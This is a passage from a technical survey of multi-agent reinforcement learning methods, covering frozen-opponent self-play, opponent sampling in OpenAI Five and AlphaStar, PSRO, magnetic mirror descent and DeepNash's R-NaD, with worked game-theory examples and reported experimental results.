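Suppose the trainer first freezes the column partner on its third action. The row agent can earn 0, 6 or 5, so it learns row 2. The trainer then freezes the row agent on row 2 and trains the column agent, which can earn −30, 7 or 6 and so switches to column 2. The row agent's best reply to column 2 is still row 2, so training settles on a payoff of 7. To reach 11, both agents would have to switch to their first actions at the same time, because the payoff is −30 if only one of them switches.

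If the trainer keeps the game and the learning method the same but starts with the column partner frozen on its first action, the row agent's three actions yield 11, −30 and 0. The row agent therefore learns row 1. Column 1 remains the best reply, so the pair get 11.

Starting with an untrained partner also leads to a joint reward of 7. A new network usually begins by choosing all its actions about equally often. Against such a partner, the three rows earn averages of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so the row agent learns the safe third row. The column agent then picks column 3 for a joint reward of 5, the row agent moves to row 2 for 6, and the column agent moves to column 2 for 7, where the reward stays.

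Row 1 becomes the best reply only if the partner already chooses column 1 more than about 61% of the time, assuming it splits its other choices evenly between the remaining columns. Training against a mixture of old partners doesn't lead the agent to row 1 either. If the first frozen partner plays column 3 and the next plays column 2, row 2 is the best reply to each of them and to any mixture of the two.

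### Improving one agent at a time

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced a version of this alternating method for planning in teams whose agents share one reward and each see only part of the situation. The algorithm, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), holds every agent's policy fixed except one, computes the best policy for that agent, and moves on to the next. It stops when no agent can increase the shared reward by changing only its own policy.

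The result is a Nash equilibrium of the team problem, but it may be only locally optimal, like the payoff of 7 in the climbing game. One remedy is to run the search several times from different starting policies and keep the best result. If each run of the climbing game starts with a frozen partner on a randomly chosen column, one run in three reaches 11, and five runs have an 87% chance of finding it. Restarting neural networks with new random parameters may help much less, because new networks tend to play nearly uniformly at first. All the runs would then start from about the same policy and settle on 7.

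In more recent algorithms, agents take turns within a single round of updates. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced two, HATRPO and HAPPO, in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. These extend TRPO and PPO, single-agent methods that limit how far a policy can move in one update. The agents collect a batch of experience together, then update one at a time in random order, each accounting for the changes that earlier agents have just made.

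The method rests on splitting up the team's advantage, which is the gain from a joint action over what the current policies earn on average. For two agents in state *s*, choosing actions *a*₁ and *a*₂:

$$A(s, a_1, a_2) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2)$$

The first term is the value of agent 1's action before agent 2 changes anything, and the second is the value agent 2 adds once agent 1's action is fixed. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive, the total is also positive.

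Agents that update simultaneously have no such protection. Suppose each of two agents picks a number, the shared reward is the product of the two numbers, and neither number can change by more than 1 in an update. The numbers start at −1/4 and 1/4, so the reward is −1/16. The first agent raises its number to 3/4 because its partner's number is positive, and the second lowers its number to −3/4 because its partner's number is negative. Either change alone would have increased the reward, but together they reduce it to −9/16. If the agents update in turn, the first again moves to 3/4. Its number is now positive, so the second moves up to 5/4, and the reward becomes 15/16.

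Kuba and colleagues prove that in the exact form of their method, the joint reward never falls from one round of updates to the next and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. A pair of agents stuck on 7 in the climbing game satisfies both conditions, since 7 is an equilibrium and the reward isn't falling. The proof also assumes exact advantages, which the practical algorithms have to estimate from samples. It covers agents that train together, so it doesn't show how they would do with a new partner that had learned a different convention.

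### Hide-and-seek and how it chose its opponents

The best-known example of agents developing strategies and counter-strategies is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

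Strategies emerged in six stages. Seekers learned to chase hiders, and hiders responded by building shelters from boxes. Seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, and hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Later, seekers found a strategy the designers hadn't anticipated, climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter, and hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

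OpenAI's summary states only that the agents trained by self-play, but the first version of the paper specifies a 5% chance in each episode of using a policy sampled from past versions. The agents therefore mostly co-trained against current policies, so the experiment is weak evidence for what freezing each side in turn produces.

The results also depended on using large batches of experience for each update. With the two smallest batch sizes OpenAI reports, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the time allowed. A sequence of new strategies does not by itself show that the final agents would beat all the earlier ones.

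### Forgetting earlier opponents

A learner can lose to an opponent it once beat either because the rules of the game make its new strategy lose to that opponent or because it has forgotten a skill. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays scissors beats paper but must lose to rock. In a game where agents can observe and react, one policy may be able to handle both opponents. For example, a simulated wrestler could learn to sidestep an opponent that charges and push one that waits. It has forgotten a skill if it could once sidestep but lost that ability while training against the opponent that waits.

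A neural network can lose an earlier skill while learning a new one, because an update can change every parameter, including those the earlier skill depends on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. While the frozen opponent never charges, the learner is not penalized for getting worse at sidestepping. Qin and colleagues identify catastrophic forgetting as a central weakness of alternating training with a single network, and say that it can make the process fluctuate or even diverge.

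Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simulated sumo game between four-legged robots. Each agent trained only against the latest version of itself, and the final agent then played against snapshots saved during training. Several of the agents trained with PPO lost to a significant portion of their earlier versions. Others had very uneven results, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of forgetting.

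Some versions of PPO penalize large changes to the policy in a single update. The two versions with the strongest penalties showed little forgetting, but they were weaker than the researchers' own method throughout training. That method ties the policy to a chain of hidden copies, each changing more slowly than the last, which pulls the current policy toward its older behaviour. Its final agents beat almost all their past selves and lost only narrowly to a few recent ones. The comparison covers one game and three runs of the new method. It also doesn't separate forgetting from cycles in the game, since both can make an agent lose to its past selves.

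The agents in this experiment faced only one recent style of play at a time. Freezing did not cause the losses, because no opponent was a stored snapshot, but a schedule that always freezes the latest opponent has the same weakness.

To tell the two causes apart, researchers can train another policy against the old and new opponents together. If it learns to beat both, the game did not force the original learner to lose its earlier skill. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the network may be too small or the training too short.

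The usual remedy is to keep old snapshots in a pool of opponents. Qin and colleagues also protect the learner's own skills by training a new sub-network at each stage and leaving the older ones unchanged. A separate network selects which sub-network acts at each moment, so the agent can switch styles mid-game. They report less forgetting in a small poker game, a treasure hunt on a grid and a simple real-time strategy game. The model grows with every stage, so they cap the number of sub-networks.

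## Choosing which frozen opponents to train against

A pool of old snapshots only helps if the learner meets the right ones often enough, so the trainer has to decide which policies to store and how often to play each. Changing how often each is played can change the policy the learner ends up with, even if the pool stays the same. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool holds eight snapshots that always play paper and two that always play rock. If the trainer draws all ten equally often, the best reply is scissors, which earns an average of 0.6 a round. If the trainer gives half the games to each style, the best reply is paper, which averages 0.5, while scissors averages zero.

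### Sampling from recent history

A simple rule is to ignore snapshots older than some cut-off and draw evenly from the rest. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, compared several cut-offs. They noticed that when two agents each trained against the other's most recent version, one could pull ahead early and the other never recovered. They therefore drew an old version of the opponent for each game. If *v* is the opponent's latest training iteration, the version comes from

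$$\text{Uniform}(\delta v,\ v)$$

At iteration 4,000, a threshold of δ = 1 gives only the latest version, δ = 0.8 gives versions 3,200 to 4,000, δ = 0.5 gives versions 2,000 to 4,000, and δ = 0 gives the whole history. This window grows during training, unlike one with a fixed number of snapshots.

The researchers trained simulated sumo wrestlers with each threshold and then had the four resulting agents fight one another. They did this for two bodies, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Each win rate is an average over 30 checkpoints, taken every 100 iterations after the first 3,000, with 800 games each. Wins and losses don't add up to 100% because some games are draws.

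Humanoid sumo:

| Threshold in training | Wins vs 1.0 | Wins vs 0.8 | Wins vs 0.5 | Wins vs 0 | Average wins | Average losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (latest only) | – | 26% | 13% | 37% | 25% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 46% | – | 22% | 52% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 58% | – | 73% | 63% | 17% |
| 0 (whole history) | 55% | 36% | 16% | – | 35% | 54% |

Ant sumo:

| Threshold in training | Wins vs 1.0 | Wins vs 0.8 | Wins vs 0.5 | Wins vs 0 | Average wins | Average losses |
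|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (latest only) | – | 37% | 35% | 29% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 36% | – | 38% | 33% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 39% | – | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| 0 (whole history) | 51% | 49% | 49% | – | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest opponent alone gave the lowest average win rate for both bodies. The gap was large for the humanoid. For the ant, this method was only two percentage points behind thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, and only using the whole history was clearly better than the other choices.

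Bansal and colleagues suggest that the best threshold depends on how useful an untrained opponent is. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns little from playing against it. An untrained ant stays on its feet, and its random movements can still hinder its opponent in a small ring. They did not test this explanation separately. The comparison appears to rest on one training run per threshold, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

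Snapshots from a single run may all fight similarly. Bansal and colleagues also trained three policies at once, from different random starting parameters, and drew opponents from the current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid policy from this group did significantly better than the best of three trained separately by self-play, but for the ant, the two methods performed about equally well. They suspect that ants from different runs behave too similarly for the extra policies to add much variety.

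### OpenAI Five's quality scores

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* how OpenAI chose its training opponents. The latest policy played itself in 80% of games. In the other 20%, it played a frozen past version, to prevent the kind of forgetting they call strategy collapse.

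Each past version *i* had a quality score *q*ᵢ, and the chance of drawing it was proportional to an exponential of that score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Every 10 iterations, the system added the current policy to the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If the learner lost to a past version, the scores stayed the same. If it won, that version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

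Here *N* is the number of past versions and η is a constant, set to 0.01.

In a pool of three versions with scores of 0, 0 and −2, the selection probabilities are 46.8%, 46.8% and 6.3%. If the learner beats the third version, that version's score falls by 0.01/(3 × 0.063), or about 0.053, and its probability drops to 6.0%. A win against the first version would lower that version's score by only 0.007.

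The division by *p*ᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. The third version comes up about one-seventh as often as the first, but each loss lowers its score by about seven times as much. For every game drawn from the pool, a version's score therefore falls on average by η/*N* times the learner's win rate against it. With 100 versions and 100,000 such games, a version that the learner beats 90% of the time would lose 9 points, while one that it beats half the time would lose 5. If both started with the same score, the learner would then meet the harder version about *e*⁴, or 55, times as often as the easier one.

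These scores also gave OpenAI a rough measure of progress. When the agent was improving quickly, old versions soon stopped being chosen as opponents. Later on, the chosen opponents came from a much longer stretch of training, which Berner and colleagues take as a sign that improvement had slowed.

The OpenAI Five paper does not compare the 80/20 split with other splits, and it says the team settled many details of the system without full ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time). OpenAI Five's success therefore shows that this sampler was good enough, but not that its settings were the best.

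### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious play gives equal weight to every past policy, so a strong learner spends much of its time beating weak opponents. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) sets the weights from win rates instead. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the rule for matching learner *A* with a frozen opponent *B* from a set of candidates *C*:

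$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C' \in C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C'])}$$

The trainer chooses the function *f*. With *x* as the learner's win rate, two common choices are

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

The first favours opponents the learner loses to, and does so more strongly as *p* increases. The second favours opponents at about the learner's level.

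Suppose the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With *f*_hard and *p* = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing each by the total of 1.07 gives the probabilities in the third row:

| Rule | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% | Learner's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| *f*_hard, *p* = 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% | 29% |
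| *f*_hard, *p* = 2 | 1% | 23% | 76% | 20% |
| *f*_var | 21% | 58% | 21% | 50% |

The last column shows a drawback of concentrating on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2, the learner would lose four games in five. That may suit a strong agent with a specific weakness to fix, but it is too hard for a beginner. With *f*_var, more than half of the learner's games would be close.

Both functions give a weight of zero to an opponent that the learner always beats. If the learner later forgets how to beat that opponent, the recorded win rate stays at 100% because the two no longer play. A trainer can prevent this by giving every opponent a small minimum probability or by occasionally retesting old pairings. The minimum also covers the case where the learner always beats every opponent and the formula would divide zero by zero.

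The hardest opponent can also depend on the setting. A racing agent might lose to one rival on a winding track and to another on a straight one. Samvelyan's thesis describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the opponent and the environment together. For each stored opponent, it keeps a list of the environments in which the learner falls furthest short of its estimated best possible performance. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, agents trained with MAESTRO outperformed agents trained with several other methods.

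### AlphaStar's league

All the rules so far choose opponents from policies trained to win in general. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also trained agents to look for weaknesses. In 2019, it reached the game's Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

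AlphaStar's agents started from a network trained to imitate human games. They then trained in a "league", a shared pool to which they added copies of themselves from time to time. As KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains, each copy stayed frozen at the point where it joined. There were three kinds of learner for each of StarCraft's three playable races:

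| Learner | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | itself and everyone in the league | at intervals | never |
| Main exploiter | current and past main agents | after reaching a high win rate or a set number of steps | after each copy |
| League exploiter | everyone in the league's pool | after reaching a high win rate | sometimes |

The main agent was the one DeepMind wanted to use in the end. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) says the main exploiter was meant to find weaknesses in the main agent, and the league exploiter to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Neither kind of exploiter needed to be a good all-round player.

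In rock-paper-scissors terms, suppose the main agent has drifted towards playing paper. A main exploiter that plays only against the main agent soon learns to play scissors, and a frozen copy of it joins the pool. Because the main agent regularly loses to the copy, PFSP raises the copy's share of the games until the main agent stops relying on paper. The exploiter then restarts from the human-imitation network and looks for another weakness.

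Only the stored copies were frozen. The main agent kept learning while exploiters trained against its current version, and part of its training was ordinary self-play.

DeepMind's ablations used a simpler setting with one map and one match-up. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating and made the league harder to exploit. Self-play without past opponents also produced a high rating, but those agents forgot more, with a lower worst-case win rate against their own earlier versions.

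Zhang and colleagues point out that the league needs far more computation than a single learner. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce it with fewer resources. When the exploiters trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's did, each training period took more than 10 days, so few new opponents joined the pool. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which never restarted, and the gap widened. An exploiter that can't beat the main agent adds little, so a small project may do better with a plain pool of the agent's past versions.

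Later researchers have tried to make exploiters more efficient. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 follow-up, gives exploiters specific goals and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applies a league to simulated football and lets exploiters start from different policies, so they attack the main agent in different ways.

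### Policy-space response oracles

PFSP looks only at how the learner does against each stored policy. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the framework that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, also takes into account how the stored policies do against one another. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a good response to a given mixture of opponents, usually reinforcement learning. In a two-sided game, PSRO works as follows:

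1. Start with at least one policy for each side.
2. Play every stored policy on one side against every stored policy on the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each side, meaning a probability for each of its stored policies.
4. Freeze the mixtures. For each side, train a new policy against the other side's mixture, drawing one opponent from it for each game.
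5. Add the new policies to the pool, play the pairings that are missing from the table, and return to step 3.

The trainer stops when the budget runs out or when no new policy gains more than a small amount against the mixture. The output is the final mixture of stored policies.

Step 3 can use any rule for computing the mixture. If it uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, PSRO becomes a neural-network version of the double oracle algorithm. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace this algorithm to a 2003 paper on robust planning by McMahan and colleagues. Starting with rock on both sides, it solves rock-paper-scissors in three iterations:

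| Iteration | Stored policies | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability of that mixture | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | 1 | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | 1 | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | 0 | none gains anything |

At iteration 2, the table contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so the equilibrium of this small game plays only paper. This mixture is still as exploitable as possible, because scissors, which isn't in the table yet, always beats it. Once scissors is added, the mixture becomes the equilibrium of the full game and the algorithm stops.

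Repeated best response and fictitious play follow the same loop with different mixtures. Suppose the pool holds rock and paper:

| Method | How it sets the mixture | Weights on rock and paper | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | newest policy only | 0 and 1 | scissors |
| Fictitious play | equal weight on every stored policy | 1/2 and 1/2 | paper |
| Double oracle | equilibrium of the payoff table | 0 and 1 | scissors |

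Repeated best response and double oracle give the same result at this point. One iteration later, repeated best response returns to rock, while double oracle spreads its weight over all three policies and is finished. Fictitious play takes longer because it doesn't use the payoffs to set the weights, so it can change the weights only by adding more copies of the same policies.

In a finite two-player game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if its best responses are exact. It may have to store every possible policy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In many games, an equilibrium uses only a small share of the possible policies, but double oracle is not guaranteed to find one quickly. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that it can take exponentially many iterations in games with hidden information.

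### Keeping unlikely opponents in the mixture

An exact equilibrium can be a poor choice of training opponent while the pool is still small. In iteration 2 of the example, the learner trains only against paper, so it can become weak against rock without being penalized. In a larger game, the learner might find a narrow trick that beats the few policies in the equilibrium and play badly in every other situation.

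Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum probability of γ/n, where γ is a constant and n is the number of policies in the mixture. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, each gets at least 4% of the games.

One of their methods for finding the mixture starts from replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which successful policies gain share at the expense of others. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' mixtures and *A* is the payoff table for the first side, the share of its policy *k* changes at the rate

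$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(Ay)_k - x^\top A y\right]$$

The bracket is the policy's average payoff minus that of the whole mixture. Suppose both sides begin with half rock and half paper. Rock earns −1/2 against this mixture, and the mixture earns 0 against itself, so rock's share changes at a rate of 1/2 × (−1/2) = −1/4. A step of size 0.1 reduces it from 0.5 to 0.475. Rock's share would keep shrinking towards zero, but with γ = 0.4 and two policies, the procedure stops it at 0.2.

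The best minimum, γ, depends on the goal. In Leduc poker, a simplified six-card game, γ = 0.4 produced the least exploitable agents, while agents trained with γ = 0.1 won the most from a fixed opponent. Other researchers have blended the equilibrium with an equal mixture of all policies, added the mixtures from earlier iterations, or stopped the search for an equilibrium early.

League training goes further than PSRO by requiring its main agent to beat every opponent in the pool, whereas PSRO's new policy only has to do well against the mixture. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* argues that the league's approach exposes the agent to more styles of play.

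### What the payoff table costs

If each of *n* players has *K* stored policies, the table needs *K*ⁿ entries, and the trainer has to estimate each one by playing games:

| Players | Policies per player | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 |

With two players and *K* policies each, adding one policy to each side creates 2*K* + 1 new pairings, so adding the 101st policy to each side creates 201. With four players and 20 policies each, adding one more policy per player creates 34,481 new combinations. A win rate estimated from 100 games also has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and this noise can change the mixture when several policies are about equally strong.

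Lanctot and colleagues also proposed a version without the table, called deep cognitive hierarchies. The trainer fixes the number of levels in advance and trains a policy for every player and level at the same time, each in its own process. Level 0 plays at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of the levels below it. Each process regularly saves its policy to a shared disk and loads recent copies of the others. It adjusts its mixture as results come in, so it never needs results for every combination of policies.

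Total storage then grows with *n*²*K*² instead of *K*ⁿ. For two players, both grow with *K*², so this saves storage only with three or more players. The main benefit for a two-player game is that the levels train in parallel. However, the opponents are no longer completely frozen, because the lower levels keep learning and each process works with slightly outdated copies. In two-player Leduc poker, exploitability fell quickly at first but then levelled off, and the researchers suspect that the outdated copies were partly responsible.

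### Recent practice

Many projects avoid payoff tables, including the drone and Formula 1 projects of 2026. In a 2025 comparison on games with hidden information, Rudolph and colleagues found that simpler methods did as well as PSRO, which makes PSRO's extra work hard to justify in such games.

Much of the recent work on PSRO aims to make it more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of games needed to train new policies. In standard PSRO, each side trains separately, so the games side A plays to learn against B's frozen mixture don't help train B. Under joint experience best response, both sides play their current mixtures, and each computes its new policy from the same recorded games.

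The difficulty is that the recording may not contain the moves a learner needs to try. At iteration 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, both sides play only paper, so 10,000 recorded games would contain no evidence that scissors wins. The researchers tested several remedies:

- **Caution.** The new policy copies the old mixture wherever the recording holds too little data.
- **Random exploration.** With probability δ, each player makes a random move. At δ = 0.1, scissors would appear in about one choice in 30.
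- **Targeted exploration.** With probability δ, each player acts according to the new policy it is currently training, which concentrates the extra data on promising moves.
- **Occasional separate training.** Every *k*th iteration uses standard PSRO.

The experiments ran for 100 iterations in two poker games. In Kuhn poker, which is tiny, the shared recording worked almost as well as separate training even without a remedy. In Leduc poker, the version without a remedy stopped improving at a higher exploitability. Caution and random exploration helped somewhat, and targeted exploration performed almost as well as standard PSRO.

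With 10,000 training games per side in each iteration, standard PSRO needed 2 million games in total, while the shared method needed 1 million. Adding separate training at every tenth iteration raised that to 1.1 million and closed the remaining gap. Results were similar in three simulated movement games, where targeted exploration and standard PSRO performed about equally well. All results are averages over three random seeds.

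These totals leave out the games needed to fill the payoff table, so the overall saving is less than half. A shared recording should save more when there are more sides to train, but the experiments had only two.

Bighashdel and colleagues also prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games. If each new policy is within ε of a best response to the exploring opponents, then when PSRO stops, neither player can gain more than ε + 2*R*δ by changing policy, where *R* is the highest possible payoff minus the lowest. At δ = 0.1, exploration adds at most 0.2*R*. Targeted exploration worked best at δ = 0.5, where the bound is at least *R*. No player can gain more than *R* in any case, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, and only the experiments support using it.

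## When to train without frozen opponents

The methods described so far stabilise training by storing old opponents. In two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, a trainer can often do without stored opponents. Both sides play the latest policy, and a change to the learning rule stops them from cycling through the same strategies.

### Damping the cycle

In the matching pennies example, simultaneous gradient steps made the players spiral away from equilibrium. Suppose each update now also pulls both players towards a reference policy, here an even chance of heads and tails. With step size η and a pull of strength α, the updates become:

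$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t - \eta\, y_t}{1 + \alpha\eta} \qquad y_{t+1} = \frac{y_t + \eta\, x_t}{1 + \alpha\eta}$$

At each step, the squared distance from equilibrium is multiplied by (1 + η²)/(1 + αη)². The numerator comes from the outward push described earlier, and the denominator comes from the pull. At η = 0.1, the players spiral inwards if α is above about 0.05. At η = 1, α has to be above 0.41, so larger updates need a stronger pull.

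The pull has a cost when the reference is not the equilibrium. Suppose the stakes change so that B's average gain is (*x* − 0.2)*y*. At equilibrium, A now shows heads 70% of the time and B still shows heads 50% of the time. With η = 0.1, the pull has these effects:

| Strength of pull, α | Distance from resting point after 200 steps (start = 1) | B's chance of heads at the resting point |
|---|---|---|
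| 0 | 2.7 | 50%, but B moves away from it |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.5 | less than 0.001 | 42% |

A stronger pull makes the players settle faster but slightly farther from equilibrium. Trainers can get some of the speed and some of the accuracy by starting with a strong pull and large updates, then reducing both.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, turned this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Each new policy is the one that maximises a score with three terms:

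$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

- **Expected value.** *q*ₜ(*a*) is the average return from action *a* against the current opponent. This term favours actions that are winning now.
- **Pull towards the reference.** KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another and is zero only when they are the same. This term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, the "magnet".
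- **Limit on the update.** The last term penalises distance from the current policy πₜ. A smaller η makes the penalty larger, so the policy moves less.

If ρ gives every action the same probability, the second term has the same effect as an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable.

With a fixed list of actions, the new policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

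Suppose two copies of the rock-heavy policy, which plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, play each other. On average, rock earns 0, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4. With η = 1, a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, the update changes the policy to 47% rock, 32% paper and 21% scissors. Without the magnet, the result is 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the exact version converges exponentially fast if η is small enough relative to α. With α = 0, a simple form of the algorithm cycles or diverges at any step size. The proof does not cover neural networks, and it guarantees convergence only to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones. A fixed magnet therefore leaves the policy somewhat exploitable no matter how long training lasts, as Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer*.

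PPO has similar parts. It limits each update by clipping, and most implementations offer an entropy bonus.

### Freezing a reference policy in DeepNash

Another way to remove the error is to move the reference. DeepMind did this in DeepNash, its program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call the method regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). It repeats three steps:

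1. Hold a reference policy fixed for each player and use it to adjust the rewards.
2. Let both players learn in the adjusted game until their policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new references.

If the learner plays π with reference ρ, and its opponent plays μ with reference ν, the learner's adjusted reward for actions *a* and *b* is:

$$\tilde r(a,b) = r(a,b) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)} + \alpha \log\frac{\mu(b)}{\nu(b)}$$

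When a player takes an action that it now chooses more often than its reference policy does, its reward falls and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both players' reference policies start at 99.9% heads, with α = 0.2. The players first settle at about 90% and 26% heads. Solving the same equations with these policies as the new references gives about 47% and 39%, and another round gives 48% and 50%. In the exact version, the sequence converges to a Nash equilibrium.

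R-NaD resembles staged self-play in that it holds a policy fixed and later replaces it, but it uses this policy only to adjust the reward for each action, never to choose moves in a game. A learner can get more reward by exploiting a frozen opponent's mistakes. In R-NaD, the opponent in every game is still learning, so DeepNash has no old opponent to overfit to, even though its reference policy stays fixed for many updates.

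Perolat and colleagues argue that training against past versions of an agent lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune. Their own system also needed adjustments that their theory didn't cover. Its network gave every legal move some probability, including obvious mistakes, so they added steps to remove very unlikely moves.

### A comparison of seven algorithms

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether well-tuned, ordinary policy-gradient methods can match algorithms designed for games with hidden information. They used five games: liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and a small form of Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. They wrote software that finds an exact best response to a policy in under two minutes, so they could measure exploitability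 without training an attacker.

They tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each of seven algorithms, running every setting on every game with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, so that a lucky first run would not decide the result. This added 1,750 runs, and each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

| Basis of the method | Algorithm | Exploitability result |
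|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | PPO, PPG, MMD | lowest overall, with little difference between the three |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | R-NaD | matched or came close to them in a few cases, usually worse |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | matched or came close to them in a few cases, usually worse |
| Double oracle | PSRO | poor in most games, with occasional success in dark hex |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | ESCHER | uncompetitive in every game |

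PPG is similar to PPO but trains its policy and value estimates in separate phases. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each alternative action would have done at every decision.

The paper plots most of the exploitability results, but gives figures for PSRO in four games. The scale runs from 0 at equilibrium to 1 for a policy that loses every game to its worst opponent:

| Game | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
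|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 or lower | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 or lower | 0.99 |
| Dark hex | 0.72 or lower | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.75 or lower | 1.00 |

In a separate check of their MMD code, the researchers estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. The true values may be higher, but the gap from PSRO is large.

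Methods based on best responses are weak partly for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses, and after 512 iterations its average policy still had an exploitability of 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation reached 0.0004 in the same number of iterations.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of freezing opponents. R-NaD and ESCHER also train without a pool of frozen opponents, yet they usually did worse than PPO. PSRO and NFSP differed from the winning methods in their learning algorithm as well as their opponents, because they learned their best responses with deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action. PSRO might do better if it learned its best responses with PPO.

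The results also depended heavily on tuning. Entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while the defaults in common libraries range from 0 to 0.01. This may explain why PPO looked weak in earlier comparisons. The researchers say they have not established their hypothesis, because they tested only one version of each competing method and four of their five games are similar.

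Later work suggests that policy gradients could still be improved. *VRPO*, the method in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), achieved over 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and MMD baselines on three of these games, using about 5% more compute.

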